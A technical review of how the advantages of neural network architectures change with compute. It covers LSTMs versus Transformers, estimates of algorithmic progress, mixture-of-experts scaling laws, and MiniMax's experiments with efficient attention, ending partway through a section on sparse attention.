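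Among small models, adding layers worked better than widening them, and letting the model see the whole source sentence at once worked better than making it read from left to right. The designs that did worst when small often gained the most from extra parameters. At larger sizes, the difference between deep and wide models almost disappeared, and the single-stack models that saw the whole source performed similarly to the encoder-decoder. Models that read from left to right and also learned to predict the source text remained clearly behind. Zhang and colleagues concluded that many published improvements on the Transformer might not carry over to large models and that researchers should retest them.

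The losses of two designs converge as both approach the same irreducible loss, even if the compute-equivalent gain of one over the other is the same at every scale. A narrowing gap in loss therefore does not mean that the gain is shrinking. Checking whether it is requires converting the loss gap into compute or data.

Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, did this for data. They trained translation models on datasets ranging from 500,000 to 512 million sentence pairs and fitted this formula:

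L(D) = k·(1/D + M)^p

D is the number of sentence pairs, M reflects the limit set by the model's size, and k and p are fitted constants. They compared an encoder-decoder Transformer, a single-stack Transformer and a hybrid with a Transformer encoder and an LSTM decoder, each with about 300 million parameters. The same exponent p fitted all three. While data is the main limit, 1/D is much larger than M, so the loss is approximately k·D^(−p). Setting the losses of two designs equal then gives

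D₁/D₂ = (k₁/k₂)^(1/p)

The worse design needs a fixed multiple of the better design's data to reach any given loss. Bansal and colleagues concluded that minor changes to an architecture would improve only the constant k. They left open whether this would hold for very different kinds of network.

Two architectures with similar scaling exponents can still change rank as compute grows. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared encoder-decoder models with decoder-only models, the single-stack design used for most chatbots, at sizes from 150 million to 8 billion parameters. The two had similar scaling exponents on general text, but the encoder-decoder models were slightly better at low compute and the decoder-only models were better at higher compute. When two designs start out this close, even a small difference in how they scale can reverse their order.

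## From LSTMs to Transformers: an advantage that grows with compute

Encoder-decoder and decoder-only models are both Transformers, and they scale in almost the same way. The LSTM, the usual network for language before 2017, differs from both far more than they differ from each other. Experiments comparing it with the Transformer are the main evidence that one architecture's advantage over another can keep growing with compute.

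### How an LSTM reads

An LSTM carries two vectors from each token to the next, a memory c and an output h. At step t it computes

c_t = f_t ⊗ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊗ g_t

h_t = o_t ⊗ tanh(c_t)

The gates f_t, i_t and o_t hold numbers between 0 and 1, and g_t holds new content that the network might store. The network computes all four from the current token and the previous output h_(t−1). It keeps the old memory where entries of f_t are near 1 and erases it where they are near 0. The gate i_t controls how much new content enters the memory, and o_t controls how much of the memory reaches the output. Tanh maps its inputs to values between −1 and 1.

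An LSTM's memory stays the same size however long the text gets. To use a name from the first sentence at the end of a long passage, the LSTM has to retain it through hundreds of updates, while fitting later information into the same space. A Transformer instead keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, and attention can fetch information from any of them in one step. However, the work of comparing tokens grows with the square of the text's length, while an LSTM's work grows only in proportion to it.

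The Transformer also makes better use of hardware during training. Step t of an LSTM needs the output of step t−1, so the network must process tokens one after another. This would leave a graphics processor mostly idle, since it can perform thousands of operations at once. A Transformer can process all positions in a training text together in a few large matrix multiplications, because the whole text is known in advance. This saves time but not FLOPs, so a compute-equivalent gain leaves it out and understates the Transformer's practical advantage.

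### Early comparisons

In their 2020 study, Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same web text with the same 1,024-token context. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the Transformers did but fell behind on later tokens, as expected with a fixed-size memory. The study plotted loss against parameter count rather than compute, so the comparison doesn't give a compute-equivalent gain.

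In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) measured loss against compute for speech models. The scaling exponent was 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for Transformers, and both approached the same irreducible loss. The LSTM was better at small sizes. With these exponents, the ratio of LSTM to Transformer compute at equal loss grows by about 40 percent for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, so the Transformer eventually overtakes it.

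### The gain in language models

Gundlach and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment on web text with one-layer LSTMs, 2017-style Transformers and modern Transformers. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture and trained every model on 40 tokens per parameter. They then took the lowest loss at each amount of compute, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a scaling law to the remainder.

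| Model | Scaling exponent α | Coefficient a |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Early Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The exponent in the formula for f(C) is 1 − 0.067/0.093 = 0.28, so the modern Transformer's gain nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extrapolating to the compute typical of 2017, Gundlach and colleagues get a gain of about 77. They cite another group's estimate of 20 to 50 at around 10^19 FLOPs.

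At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, the compute budget used for 2023, moving from the LSTM to an early Transformer brings a 352-fold gain if the Transformer is trained as Kaplan and colleagues advised, with too little of the compute going to data. A better split between model size and data multiplies that gain by 3.7, to about 1,300-fold.

The fitted laws reproduce that number only if 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs is the Transformer's budget. An LSTM would then need about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOPs to match the Transformer. If 1.3 × 10^22 were the LSTM's budget instead, the same laws would give a gain of only about 230, because the gain grows with compute and the matching Transformer would use much less of it.

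### Little change in slope after 2017

The early Transformer in these experiments lacks four later refinements: SwiGLU, RMSNorm before each block (it uses layer normalization after each block), a newer learning rate schedule, and rotary position encoding, which represents a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors. Together, these refinements raised the exponent only from 0.089 to 0.093. Taken literally, that difference would double the modern Transformer's gain over the early one between 10^15 and 10^22 FLOPs. Over the same range, the modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows by a factor of about 90.

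The refinements also helped less together than their separate gains suggested. In a model with 3.6 million parameters, moving the normalization brought a gain of 1.87, rotary encoding 1.44 and SwiGLU 1.17. Multiplying all the separate gains predicts a combined gain of 3.55, but the modern Transformer's gain over the early one was 1.33. The 1.33 is not very precise, since it comes from the fitted laws and individual training curves give 2.7. Removing one part from a design built around it exaggerates how much the part contributed. Gundlach and colleagues compare the effect to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T.

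### Accounting for a 22,000-fold improvement

The study's goal was to explain an earlier estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* used published results for 231 models and assumed that better methods act like a steady annual increase in model size and data. On that assumption, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months and fell by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023.

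Gundlach and colleagues tried to rebuild this total from individual inventions:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better split between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Later refinements and mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

Gundlach and colleagues took the twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models from the literature, not from their own experiments. Their total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better training data and better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, could account for much of the difference. They estimated a gain of up to 3 times from data and about 1.7 times from tokenizers, but left both out as too uncertain. Multiplying them in would bring the total to about 17,000, although their tests show that multiplying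 separate gains overstates the result.

The total has also changed between versions of the study. The abstract by Gundlach and colleagues for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, gives 6,930 for the same period. Forethought quotes 21,400 from an earlier version that ran to 2025. The share of progress that depends on scale has changed much less. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, put it at 91 percent in a summary of an earlier version, and the latest version gives 88 percent.

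Agreement with the 22,000 figure would be weak confirmation, because that figure is very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, a halving time of 14.3 months gives a factor of about 190, while 4.5 months gives about 17 million.

The two studies differ most on the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues compare their 77-fold gain with a 60-fold gain that they credit to "Algorithmic progress in language models". But that figure comes from an older translation result cited in the 2024 study, in which a Transformer matched a 2014 model with 61 times less compute. The 2024 study's own estimate was 7.2-fold, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. It assumed that a Transformer lowers the reducible loss by a fixed percentage at every scale, which allows the estimated gain to grow only slightly, from 6.6-fold at 10^22 FLOPs to 7.2-fold at 10^25.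 Versions of the statistical model in which exponents changed over time fitted the data nearly as well as the preferred version, so the published results cannot rule out a gain that grows with compute.

### Progress relative to what?

If gains depend on scale, the measured speed of progress depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in size, with compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate for notable models. Every model in the series has the same twofold gain over dense Transformers, which have no experts, so measured progress is zero. The gain over LSTMs, however, rises by about 63 percent a year.

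Under the fitted laws, the early Transformer's gain over the LSTM is proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.089/0.067 − 1, or about 0.33. If compute grows 4.1-fold, the gain grows by a factor of 4.1^0.33, or about 1.6, even if nobody invents anything new.

A forum essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, explains the problem more simply. Suppose everyone had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute until 2025. If the Transformer's gain over the LSTM were ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, the usual method would show a further tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though the algorithms had not changed.

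Estimated efficiency gains are much smaller when compute is held fixed. At 10^16 FLOPs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the inventions together bring a gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade. Using the earlier version's figures, Forethought calculates a 155-fold gain at a fixed 10^18 FLOPs, compared with 21,400-fold when compute grows. This lengthens the doubling time for efficiency from about 7 months to 13. Most of the 155-fold gain still comes from replacing the LSTM, which can happen only once.

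The essay also objects that the accounting omits inventions that made long texts practical, such as versions of attention that need less memory. If the listed items already explained the full factor of 22,000, some of their estimates would have to be too high. The objection is weaker against the latest total, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

### How far the extrapolation reaches

The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which took about 10^17 FLOPs by the usual estimate. The 2023 comparison involves an LSTM trained with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, more than a hundred million times as much. Even the 29-fold gain seems to need a short extrapolation, since by the fitted law the LSTM needs about 8 × 10^17 FLOPs to reach a loss of 4.4.

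To test how sensitive the total was, Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents 25 percent smaller or larger. With the predicted loss at 10^16 FLOPs held fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. With the coefficient a held fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but this test is too harsh because it also changes the losses in the range they had measured. In both tests, the changes that depend on scale still accounted for most of the progress. Varying the assumed irreducible loss from 1.6 to 2.2 made much less difference.

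The models were also so small that the exponents may reflect something other than the architecture. The largest LSTM used vectors of 384 entries and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its embedding table alone had 19.3 million parameters. That left about 1.2 million for the LSTM layer, or 6 percent of the network. In the largest Transformer, more than half of the parameters were outside the embedding table. Kaplan and colleagues had found that scaling laws become much cleaner when the parameter count excludes embeddings.

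Gundlach and colleagues used a single LSTM layer because two layers did worse at the smallest and largest sizes they tried. That was sensible for those sizes, but a network a thousand times larger might well need more depth. They took most other settings from 2017 work by Melis and colleagues on much smaller datasets. Gundlach's team checked one of these settings, dropout, a form of regularization that switches off random parts of a network during training. Removing it lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. The team acknowledges that a thorough search at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling, and that they found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs.

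Two limits on sequence length could bias the comparison in opposite directions. All models processed only 128 tokens at a time, which should favour the LSTM because it falls behind on later tokens. But training passed error signals back through only 32 tokens of the LSTM, which makes it harder for the LSTM to learn connections over longer distances.

The evidence that the gain grows with compute is stronger than the evidence for its size. A similar difference in exponents appeared in speech, and the Transformer's exponent of 0.093 falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 found by an independent study. The figure of 352 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

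### Studies that found equal exponents

Other researchers concluded that architecture hardly affects the exponent. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) tested models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Within each field, better architectures lowered the error but did not make it fall faster as the training set grew. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues found the same for translation.

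Both studies measured how error falls with data, but the exponent for compute also depends on how error falls with model size. When compute is split optimally between model size and data, its exponent is pq/(p+q), where p is the exponent for model size and q is the exponent for data. Two designs with the same q could therefore scale differently with compute. If q were 0.28 for both, a design with a p of 0.34 would have a compute exponent of 0.154, and one with a p of 0.20 would have a compute exponent of 0.117.

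Neither study compared a plain LSTM with a Transformer for translation. Hestness and colleagues used an LSTM that already had attention, and the hybrid that Bansal and colleagues tested had a Transformer as its encoder. In both systems, attention gave the decoder access to the whole source sentence, so the LSTM did not have to compress it into a single memory. Their results are therefore compatible with the Transformer having a growing advantage over a plain LSTM.

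### Newer recurrent networks

Not every network that keeps a running memory as it reads scales as poorly as the LSTM. The xLSTM replaces the LSTM's memory vector with a matrix, which can hold more. In the version that researchers have scaled furthest, the gates no longer depend on the previous output, so training can run in parallel. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared the xLSTM with Transformers in 672 training runs. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and the runs used between 2.8 × 10^18 and 8.5 × 10^22 FLOPs, far more compute than Gundlach and colleagues used.

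At every budget in this range, the xLSTM had a lower loss than the Transformer. Its exponent was slightly smaller, 0.047 against 0.050 at 22 tokens per parameter, and this was still true when the models trained on more data. If the difference is real, the xLSTM's gain shrinks by about 14 percent with each tenfold increase in compute. The difference may mean nothing, though, because Beck and colleagues fitted these exponents to the whole loss without subtracting an irreducible part. Exponents fitted this way, like the slopes in the 2022 comparison, are biased against designs with a lower loss. The 0.047 also can't be compared with the plain LSTM's 0.067, because the latter describes only the reducible loss.

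There is still reason to expect the xLSTM's advantage to shrink somewhat as models grow. The runs behind these exponents used texts of 8,192 tokens, and much of the advantage comes from avoiding the compute that attention needs at such lengths. By Kaplan and colleagues' operation count, comparing tokens adds a fraction n/(12d) to the rest of a Transformer's compute, where n is the length of the text and d the length of the vectors. At 8,192 tokens, that is 89 percent for vectors of 768 entries but only 17 percent for vectors of 4,096. As models get wider, avoiding attention therefore saves a smaller share of the compute, unless the texts get longer too.

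NXAI, a company that develops the xLSTM, employs three of the five researchers who made the comparison, and the team measured loss but not performance on other tasks. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that recurrence alone explains the plain LSTM's poor scaling. Its small memory and strictly sequential training are more likely causes, though no experiment has separated their effects.

### Is pretraining progress mostly data?

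Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, asked what had improved language models since 2019. For each year, they took a published training recipe (the architecture, optimizer and other training settings) and a public text dataset, then trained models on different combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOPs. The recipes ran from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, to OLMo-2, an open model that represented 2025. Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

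At 10^19 FLOPs, better data alone raised efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes alone raised it by a factor of 3.7. If these gains were independent, together they would raise efficiency by a factor of about 44. But when Patel and Han changed both, efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. The gains overlap, as they did among the Transformer's refinements.

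GPT-2 is already a Transformer, so the comparison leaves out the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the largest contribution in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis. For later years, the two studies roughly agree that known changes to the model have brought only a modest gain at small scale. We can't determine data's contribution to the longer record from these studies, because one scored models on tests and the other kept the dataset fixed and measured loss.

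Patel and Han also doubt that their ratio holds for large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, so careful filtering may help it more than it helps a large one. Some changes to the model matter mainly because they keep very large runs stable or make them fit in memory, benefits that would hardly show in a test at 10^19 FLOPs.

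## Mixture-of-experts models: a gain once predicted to vanish

Small experiments can also wrongly suggest that a gain will disappear in larger models. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, performed well in Google's 2021 retest but erratically in the 2022 comparison of model sizes. That year, researchers at DeepMind also fitted a scaling law which implied that the benefit of such designs would vanish in very large models. Later studies increased training data along with model size and found no sign that the benefit would vanish.

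### How routing works

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward block with several parallel blocks, the experts, and a small network called a router. For a token with vector x, the router multiplies x by a parameter matrix to get one score per expert. A softmax turns the scores into weights. The layer then runs only the K experts with the highest weights and adds up their weighted outputs:

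y = Σ wᵢ(x)·Fᵢ(x), over the K chosen experts

Fᵢ is expert i and wᵢ is its weight. The weights also make it possible to train the router, because they change smoothly and so provide a gradient, which the all-or-nothing choice of an expert does not. Most versions add a penalty for uneven use, since otherwise a few experts could receive most of the tokens.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of its parameters, called the active parameters, for each token, while a dense model uses all of them. If the token vectors have length d, a typical dense layer has about 4d² parameters in attention and 8d² in the feed-forward block. Replacing that block with 64 experts of the same size gives the layer 516d² parameters instead of 12d², or 43 times as many. If each token goes to one expert, the compute per token rises only by the small amount the router uses.

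### A benefit that shrank with model size

For *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), Clark, de las Casas and colleagues trained 168 models with 15 million to 1.3 billion active parameters and up to 512 experts in every second layer. They tried three ways of assigning tokens to experts: a learned router with a balancing step, a router trained by reinforcement learning, and a fixed rule based on the token's identity. They trained each model on 130 billion tokens.

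Adding experts lowered the loss at every model size, but by less in larger models. With the learned router, the loss fell in proportion to n^(−0.035) at 15 million active parameters and n^(−0.019) at 1.3 billion, where n is the number of experts. For the dense models, the loss fell in proportion to N^(−0.078), where N is the number of parameters. By these figures, using 64 experts lowered the loss of the smallest model as much as making it 6.5 times as large would have, but for the largest model the equivalent increase was only 2.8-fold. Because all the models trained on the same number of tokens, these ratios are also compute-equivalent gains.

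Clark and colleagues described the trend with this formula:

log L = a·log N + b·log n + c·log N·log n + d

L is the loss and N is now the number of active parameters. The formula uses an adjusted value of n, the number of experts, because the benefit levels off when that number is very small or very large. Multiplying the adjusted n by ten changes log L by b + c·log N. For the learned router, b is −0.108 and c is 0.009, so the benefit reaches zero at log N = −b/c = 12, or about a trillion active parameters. With unrounded coefficients, Clark and colleagues put this cutoff at 937 billion. They put it at 85 billion and 83 billion for the other two methods.

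These cutoffs are very sensitive to small errors. For the fixed rule, the published coefficients of −0.136 and 0.012 give a cutoff of about 215 billion instead of 83 billion because they are rounded. Clark and colleagues warned that an error in the second decimal place of b could move a cutoff by orders of magnitude. They also trained one larger model, with 7 billion active parameters and 64 experts, and it clearly beat a dense model of the same active size.

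They also warned that their numbers applied only to training on 130 billion tokens, and they expected the cutoffs to rise with longer training. Because every model was trained on the same number of tokens, the smallest got about 8,700 tokens per active parameter and the largest about 100. A model at the 937-billion cutoff would get one token for every seven active parameters, compared with the usual recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter for dense models. With 64 experts, each expert is also trained on only about one token in 64, or 2 billion in total, regardless of its size.

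One of their own tests suggested that longer training would increase the gain from experts. Training the smallest dense model four times as long lowered its loss by 0.05, while the same change lowered the loss of a version with 512 experts by 0.07.

The formula also has no term for irreducible loss, which makes up a larger share of the total loss as models improve. This could explain some of the shrinking benefit.

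### Longer training and smaller experts

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) varied both training length and expert size in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. They ran more than 100 experiments, training on 16 to 130 billion tokens and mostly using models with 64 times as many feed-forward parameters as a dense model.

They described expert size by its granularity G, the width of a standard feed-forward block divided by the width of one expert. At G = 4, the layer has four times as many experts, each a quarter as wide, and sends each token to four of them. The total and active parameter counts stay the same apart from the router, but the router can choose among many more combinations. The fitted law is

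L = E + (A + g/G^γ)/N^p + B/D^q

This formula adds a granularity term to the earlier law for model size and data. N counts all the parameters, including the inactive ones. With the fitted values A = 18.1, g = 2.1 and γ = 0.58, raising the granularity G from 1 to 16 lowers the model-size term by about 8 percent.

Finer experts also increase the router's computation. In one small model, G = 8 reached a low loss in less running time than G = 16, because the extra routing at G = 16 took more time than the finer experts saved. Krajewski and colleagues therefore included the router's operations when they looked for the best design at each compute budget.

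They predicted that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOPs would match a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. Above 10^25 FLOPs, the predicted ratio exceeds 40. Both figures are extrapolations, since the largest runs used only about 2 × 10^19 FLOPs. With experts of the standard size, the fitted law gives a ratio of about 11 near 2 × 10^20 FLOPs. Mixture-of-experts models therefore beat the dense Transformer even without finer experts, which roughly double the gain.

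Krajewski and colleagues attributed the conflict with the 2022 prediction to the fixed training length. If models grow but the number of training tokens does not, they eventually become so undertrained that dense models outperform mixture-of-experts models. If the training data grows too, mixture-of-experts models stay ahead. This explanation is plausible, but their fitted law does not reproduce the crossover, since at 130 billion tokens it predicts that the mixture-of-experts model performs better at every size.

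Their evidence that the gain grows is also weaker than their evidence that it is large. The published values give nearly equal compute exponents of 0.0645 for mixture-of-experts models with a fixed G and 0.0632 for dense models. When Krajewski and colleagues refitted the mixture-of-experts law without the best fifth of the models, its exponent fell to 0.0628. Some of the predicted growth comes from using finer experts in larger models. Even so, the rounded coefficients give a gain of roughly 30 rather than 40 at the highest budgets.

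### Comparisons with tuned settings

Krajewski and colleagues used the same maximum learning rate for every model. In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group instead fitted separate rules for dense and mixture-of-experts models, covering the best learning rate, batch size and split between model size and data. They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion total parameters.

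These rules support the explanation based on training length. At 10^20 FLOPs, the best mixture-of-experts model used about a third less compute per token than the best dense model and trained on about 54 percent more tokens. Training both on the same number of tokens therefore tends to disadvantage the mixture-of-experts model.

Tian and colleagues found that the gain grew with compute and with the number of experts. When they added experts but kept the compute per token constant, the loss fell at every budget they tested, even when each token used only 0.8 percent of the experts. For a model that uses 3.1 percent of its experts and has near-optimal granularity, their fitted law gives a gain of about 4.6 at 10^20 FLOPs and 7.2 at 10^22, an increase of about a quarter for each tenfold increase in compute.

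Tian and colleagues found that making the experts smaller helped only up to a granularity of about 12 at all budgets, while Krajewski and colleagues had seen steady improvement over most of their range. Tian and colleagues also tested finer experts, because the same granularity number means experts half as wide under their definition. They attribute their smaller gains to separate tuning and to a less sparse baseline, which used one expert in 32 instead of one in 64.

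They then tested the predicted sevenfold gain with a larger model, Ling-mini-beta, which has 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active. They compared it with a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters. After both had trained on a trillion tokens, their losses differed by about 0.01. Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 across the language, knowledge, code and mathematics tests, against 44.0 for the dense model. But it scored lower on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, with 35.7 against 48.0.

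The dense model learned faster at first and Ling-mini-beta caught up later, so a short screening run could have favoured the dense design. The sevenfold figure is also specific to this training length. A larger dense model trained on fewer tokens might have reached the same loss with less compute than the 6.1-billion-parameter model used.

A sevenfold gain is much larger than the twofold gain that Gundlach and colleagues took from earlier studies. They acknowledge that newer ways of increasing the number of experts might bring gains that depend on scale.

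### MiniMax-M2 and current practice

The Chinese company MiniMax (2026) tested finer experts while developing its M2 language models. It trained two models, each with 17.8 billion total parameters and 2 billion active ones, on 500 billion tokens. One had 32 experts and used two per token, while the other had 128 smaller experts and used eight. The finer split raises the number of possible expert combinations in each layer from 496 to about 1.4 trillion.

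| Test | 32 experts | 128 experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 19.6 | 24.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 29.7 | 32.5 |
| KorBench (reasoning with unfamiliar rules) | 14.1 | 14.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 27.4 | 27.8 |

Only the improvement on MATH is large. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a difference of 2.8 points means about five more solutions. The ARC-Challenge scores are close to the 25 percent that guessing would give. The comparison covers only one model size, so we can't tell from it whether the benefit grows with scale. MiniMax nevertheless went further in the same direction with the full M2, which uses eight of its 256 experts and 9.8 billion of its 229.9 billion parameters for each token.

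Large open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, now usually use a mixture-of-experts design. Examples include DeepSeek's models, Kimi K2 and M2, and Tian and colleagues call the design "a dominant architecture". Its exact share among the strongest closed models is harder to establish because their developers publish few details.

M2 has 9.8 billion active parameters, far below even the lowest cutoff of 83 billion, so its success does not directly test the 2022 prediction. Nobody has published a comparison of dense and mixture-of-experts models with a trillion active parameters each.

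### Variables held fixed

Clark and colleagues' formula fitted their experiments well, and they recommended mixture-of-experts models at the sizes they had tested. It would have been a mistake to treat the shrinking benefit as a property of the architecture and drop the design from plans for larger models. The larger models in their experiments also had less data per parameter, so the formula could not separate the effect of model size from the effect of having less data per parameter. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) lists five earlier scaling laws, and Clark and colleagues' is the only one that leaves out the amount of training data.

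A fit that looks excellent can still have this problem. Testing more model sizes at 130 billion tokens would have made the coefficients more precise, but it wouldn't have shown what happens when data grows too. To avoid wrongly rejecting a design, researchers need to increase data along with model size, as they would in a large run, and retune the settings for each design.

Counting only FLOPs can instead overstate the benefit of sparsity. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted a scaling law to models with up to 79 billion total parameters. For a fixed number of FLOPs, the predicted loss kept falling as the share of inactive parameters rose, up to the limit of 98.5 percent. But very sparse models need more memory and more communication between processors, so they use hardware less efficiently.

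When Sarkar and colleagues instead fixed the budget at four servers for five days, the best design was less sparse. Its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest design, which would have processed fewer tokens in the same five days. In training runs of models with up to 250 billion total parameters, they confirmed that the ranking of designs reversed when they measured the budget in hardware time rather than FLOPs.

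## MiniMax's cheaper attention: equal in small tests, weaker at scale

Mixture-of-experts layers reduce the compute used in the feed-forward blocks. When texts are long, attention can take far more compute than those blocks, and developers have tried many ways to make it more efficient. MiniMax built two models that combined full attention with a more efficient form, returned to full attention alone for M2 in October 2025, and adopted a different efficient design for M3 in 2026. MiniMax's developers say that tests on small models had not revealed a weakness that became obvious in larger ones.

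### Why long texts are expensive

Full attention compares each token with every earlier token, so a text of N tokens has about N²/2 pairs to compare. Each layer runs several copies of this calculation side by side, called heads. For every pair, a head multiplies a query by a key and then adds a weighted value to the output. With vectors of length d, each of these two steps takes about 2d operations, so a layer with H heads needs

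(N²/2) × H × 4d = 2HdN²

operations. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the work. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, use the same formula for a model with 64 heads, vectors of 128 entries and 6 billion active parameters. In a text of a million tokens, attention in one layer of that model would take about 16 billion operations per token. Multiplying by all the active parameters takes only about 12 billion.

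Developers have three main ways to cut this cost. Linear attention drops the softmax. The output for token t is then the sum of the earlier values v_i, each multiplied by k_i·q_t, and the model can compute it from a running total:

S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

y_t = S_t q_t

The matrix S stays the same size however long the text is, so the work per token is constant, but the model's memory is limited in the same way as an LSTM's. The Performer, which stalled as models grew in the 2022 comparison, uses a form of linear attention. MiniMax's early models use another form, called Lightning Attention.

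Sliding-window attention keeps the softmax but lets each token attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens, such as 4,096. Sparse attention adds a small scoring network that picks a few parts of the earlier text for each token to attend to. These parts can be any distance back, but the network may pick the wrong ones.

A hybrid model combines full-attention layers with layers that use less compute. The full-attention layers can still look up any earlier token, which matters because models that use only linear attention are poor at retrieving exact details.

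### From hybrids back to full attention

MiniMax-Text-01 and M1, both from 2025, were hybrids of Lightning Attention and full attention. Haohai Sun, who led the pretraining of M2, wrote in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that while developing Text-01, MiniMax relied on the standard tests of the time: MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, MATH and LongBench, which covers long texts. Small hybrids scored as well as models with full attention, but at a larger scale the hybrid had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several facts or steps.

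The team then built tests aimed at this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention again. Sun did not know whether those tests would still predict real performance in larger models, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses. M1's reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards good answers, also ran into serious and unexpected problems with numerical precision.

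Neither Sun's account nor the shorter version in MiniMax's report on the M2 models gives any figures, including model sizes and scores, or names the multi-hop tasks. We therefore can't calculate how the compute-equivalent gain changed, or tell whether the small models lacked the weakness or the tests failed to detect it. Small models get few multi-step questions right with any kind of attention, so a test could easily show no difference between two designs until the models are large enough to answer more of them.

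Quality was only part of the reason M2 returned to full attention. In theory, linear attention costs less to run once the text reaches a few thousand tokens. But Sun explained that it was more sensitive to low-precision storage, and that MiniMax still had to make it work with two standard ways of reducing serving costs: reusing stored results when conversations share a beginning, and drafting several tokens ahead. MiniMax might have accepted slightly lower quality if the savings had been larger.

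### Sliding windows at M2's size

MiniMax did publish figures for another kind of hybrid, which used sliding windows in part of M2's attention. The first seven rows show results after pretraining, and the rest show results after fine-tuning:

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, finding common words, 32K tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
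| RULER, finding common words, 128K tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER, several lookups at once, 128K tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| MTOB (translating with a reference text), into English | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| MTOB, from English | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| GAIA (research with tools) | 53.4 | 51.5 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom support | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| τ²-Bench, retail support | 62.3 | 67.5 |
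| XBench (web research) | 58.0 | 63.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 23.1 | 27.2 |

The hybrid showed no loss on MMLU and MATH, but it did much worse when it had to use information spread through a very long text. A team that ran only those two benchmarks would have missed this. The results on practical tasks are less consistent, and some of those tests are small. GAIA had 103 questions here, so the difference is about two answers.

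The gap grows with the length of the text, but both models in this comparison are the same size, so we can't tell whether the gap also grows with model size. A much smaller model might have shown the same gap if MiniMax had tested it on 128,000 tokens.

MiniMax also made the hybrids by converting a model that already had full attention, then continuing its pretraining for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. Sun thought the conversion caused much of the trouble. Some heads learn early in pretraining to retrieve information from far back in the text, and later training can hardly shift that retrieval to other heads. The team could keep full attention in the heads it identified as important, but was unlikely to find them all. A model trained with sliding windows from the start could learn to retrieve through the layers that have full attention. The results are therefore good evidence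 against this kind of conversion but weaker evidence against sliding-window hybrids in general.

### How MiniMax tested sparse attention for M3

For M3, MiniMax chose sparse attention, and its published tests, which Lai, Sun and others wrote up, were much more thorough. The design splits the text into blocks of 128 tokens. A small indexer compares the current token with the earlier ones and gives each block the score of its best-matching token. The layer then applies ordinary softmax attention to 16 blocks, which always include the current one and contain at most 2,048 tokens in total.

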